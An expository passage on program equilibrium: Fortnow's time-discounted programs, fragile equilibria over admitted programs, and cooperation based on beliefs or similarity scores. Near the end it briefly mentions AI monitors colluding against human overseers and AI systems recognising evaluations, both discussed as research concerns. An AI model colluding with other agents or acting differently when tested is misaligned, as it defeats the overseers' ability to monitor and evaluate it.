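When this program played its own copy, it would have to take the opposite of the action it takes. So the language can't contain a program that runs all the others, and no program in it can follow a rule that starts by running every opponent to completion. A program can run its opponent for a limited number of steps, but some opponents will take longer. It can still search for proofs of limited length, which may establish what such an opponent does without running it.

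### Charging for running time

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, lets players submit any deterministic program but multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps their program takes and δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current technology, so a million steps would reduce the payoff by about a millionth. A player whose program never outputs an action gets 0. If only one player's program outputs an action, that player gets the best payoff possible with that action, after the discount.

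Since all payoffs are at least 0, players have no reason to submit a program that runs forever. The other player can therefore use simulation as a punishment:

```
1  if the opponent's text is not the agreed one, run the opponent on
   this program's text, and output the action that gives its player
   the lowest payoff
2  otherwise, play this program's part in the agreement
```

If a deviator's program halts, line 1 computes its action before the punisher selects a reply. If the deviator's program runs the punisher in turn, neither program halts and the deviator gets 0.

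This is a stronger punishment than Tennenholtz's programs can carry out. In a version of matching pennies where the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0, Tennenholtz's punisher chooses a side at random, so the deviator averages 1. Fortnow's punisher first sees which side the deviator's program chooses and then wins every time. Players can therefore agree to very unequal divisions, such as an average of 1.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Fortnow's folk theorem also covers coordinated random choices, because the programs combine random strings from both texts, as in the later sketch by Cooper and colleagues.

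The theorem guarantees payoffs arbitrarily close to the agreed ones, provided δ is close enough to 1 and each player could get more than the punishment payoff. Without the second condition, discounting for time can undermine an agreement. Fortnow gives a game in which player 1 can get a payoff of 1 by playing U, whatever player 2 does, and can never get more. Player 1 would gain by submitting "output U" instead of a longer program, since it gets the same payoff without the delay. Player 2 would then play the best reply to U, and the agreement would fail.

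Discounting even gives an equilibrium in a game that has none when players choose their actions directly. Two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins 100, or they get 50 each if the numbers are equal. This game has no equilibrium because any number loses to a higher one. In Fortnow's program game, both players submit the same program, which names 1 if the opponent's program is a copy of itself. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher than that program's output. A player who deviates gets 0, so both players accept the discounted payoff of slightly less than 50.

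Discounting reduces the payoff from longer analysis but doesn't make any question decidable. Suppose a player would get 4 instead of 3 by identifying an unconditional cooperator. With Fortnow's δ, the discount exceeds the gain after about 290 billion steps. Even if each case took only one step, a search through all the settings of 39 input bits would take longer than that.

The organiser still faces the halting problem. If player 1's program has stopped and player 2's is still running, player 1's payoff depends on whether player 2's program will ever stop. Waiting longer doesn't reduce the difference between the two possible payoffs, because player 1's discount depends only on player 1's running time. Fortnow considers a discount that uses both running times, but prefers not to penalise one player because the other's program is slow.

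### Equilibrium against the admitted programs

A program equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by switching to another admitted program. In the table, OBot defects against TitForTatBot while TitForTatBot cooperates, so OBot's player gets 4. No other listed program gets more than 3 against TitForTatBot. Removing OBot would therefore make a pair of TitForTatBots an equilibrium, even though TitForTatBot would be just as easy to exploit as before.

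Adding a program can also break an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues found one in which both players choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DUPOC with probability 1/9. All three cooperate with each other, so both players get 3. No program on the list does better against this mixture, but a program that recognises DUPOC's text, cooperates with it and defects against every other program would. It would get 4 from CooperateBot, 1 from TitForTatBot and 3 from DUPOC, for an average of about 3.22.

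The equilibrium is therefore only as reliable as the organiser's ability to keep other programs out. A rule that admits "all programs that always halt" allows many deviations, but nobody can enforce it in general. The organiser can enforce a rule about the program's text, a fixed time limit, or a requirement to attach a proof that the program halts, but each of these also excludes some programs that always halt.

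Halting against the other admitted programs is a property of the whole set, so an organiser can't always judge programs one at a time. Consider this program:

```
1  if the opponent's text equals this program's text, output Cooperate
2  otherwise, run the opponent on this program's text and copy its action
```

A program that runs any opponent whose text differs from its own can halt against its own copy and against both constant programs. So can a second version with one extra space. But if the two versions play each other, each runs the other forever. An organiser could admit either version but not both, so no set of programs that all halt against each other contains every reasonable choice. If every match among a finite list of programs halts, the organiser can eventually confirm this by running them all, but if one doesn't, the organiser may never find out.

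### Replacing source code with a belief

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive a *belief* about their opponent instead of its text. A belief assigns a probability to each program on a finite list. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each program the opponent might submit.

Each of the eight programs has a version that uses beliefs about which program its opponent is. This version works out its response to each candidate separately, then cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its *caution* level. For example, if the belief assigns a probability of 0.7 to DUPOC and 0.3 to DefectBot, the belief version of DUPOC cooperates if α is at most 0.7. If it cooperates and the opponent is DefectBot, it gets 0, so it can be exploited, unlike the original DUPOC.

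Beliefs can support cooperation only if they reveal enough about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program and any belief it might receive, the player could substitute another program that gives the opponent the same belief but takes whichever action the player wants. If both players can do this, the equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. The proof is that a player can switch to the most profitable action without changing the opponent's belief, so the opponent can't respond.

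For their experiments, they built beliefs from two measures of the distance between programs. The behavioural distance counts the opponents on the list against which two programs act differently. The syntactic distance is the number of parts of the code that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one program into the other, divided by the size of the larger program. With either measure, a candidate at distance d from the actual opponent gets a probability proportional to e^(−d/T). A small T concentrates the belief on the actual opponent, and a large T spreads it almost evenly over the list.

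Duclaux and colleagues then converted T into a transparency level between 0 and 1. Picking one of the eight programs at random leaves three bits of uncertainty about its identity. The transparency level is the fraction of those bits removed, on average, by drawing one candidate from the belief about the program. They tested levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with nine caution levels. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

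The table gives the lowest transparency level at which both players always cooperate in some equilibrium:

| Caution level α | Behavioural distance | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to sustain cooperation. At or above the transparency threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural beliefs, where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20 percent of the time.

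Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents that monitor one another, where mutual cooperation can mean colluding against human overseers. To prevent this, a designer would try to keep transparency below the threshold.

The thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs as well as on how much information the beliefs contain, so a different rule for using the same beliefs could produce very different thresholds. Each program receives the whole belief, not one candidate drawn from it. With the actions in the table of eight programs, the actual opponent is the only candidate at distance 0, so it always has the highest probability. A program that picked the most probable candidate would therefore identify its opponent correctly at any transparency level above 0. The programs in the experiment add up probabilities instead, which is why they fail to cooperate at low levels.

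The results also assume that DUPOC defects in the two matches marked with question marks. If it cooperates in them, high transparency still supports cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency and disappear when transparency rises above those ranges.

### A single similarity score

Programs receive even less information in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives one number measuring its similarity to its opponent, and uses this number to set its probabilities of cooperating and defecting.

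Such a score needn't be exact. Suppose two programs cooperate fully if their score shows no difference, and player 2 switches to a program that cooperates with probability 1 − x. Player 2 gains x by defecting more often, but loses 3s if player 1's program responds to the score by cooperating with probability 1 − s. The switch gives player 2 no net gain if s is at least x/3, so the score could understate the change by a factor of up to three.

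The score has to reflect changes in what a program does. Under the syntactic distance, changing one "Cooperate" to "Defect" in a program with 100 parts produces a distance of 0.01, even if the program then defects against everyone. Completely rewriting a program without changing any of its actions would also produce a large distance.

### Who computes the summary?

A program that receives a belief or a score doesn't have to analyse its opponent, but whoever produces the belief or score does. If it is supposed to describe behaviour against every possible opponent, producing it runs into the original undecidable question. For example, an exact behavioural distance between CooperateBot and a program that runs M for n steps would be 0 if and only if M never halts.

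The distance can be approximated if it gives less weight to later opponents. Suppose opponent 0 has weight 1/2, opponent 1 has weight 1/4, and so on. For programs that always halt, running each one against the first 20 opponents determines the distance to within one part in a million. But the player's own program may be very far down the list. With 100 possible characters, even a ten-character program could be around number 10²⁰, and the way the opponent treats it would have almost no effect on the distance. An accurate summary of the opponent's general behaviour could therefore contain almost no information about the match itself.

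A finite set of tests can include the player's own program, but an opponent can pass the tests and act differently in any other match, like the decoy that passes PrudentBot's probe. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters such deviations only if a program can't tell real inputs from test inputs. They see the same problem in AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

The experiments use a finite list of programs, which avoids the undecidable question because the designer needs only the table of actions. But two entries in that table are uncertain. If DUPOC cooperates in both of those matches, its row is identical to CUPOD's and the behavioural distance between them is 0. A summary based on that distance would then not distinguish them, although two copies of DUPOC get 3 each and two copies of CUPOD get 1 each.
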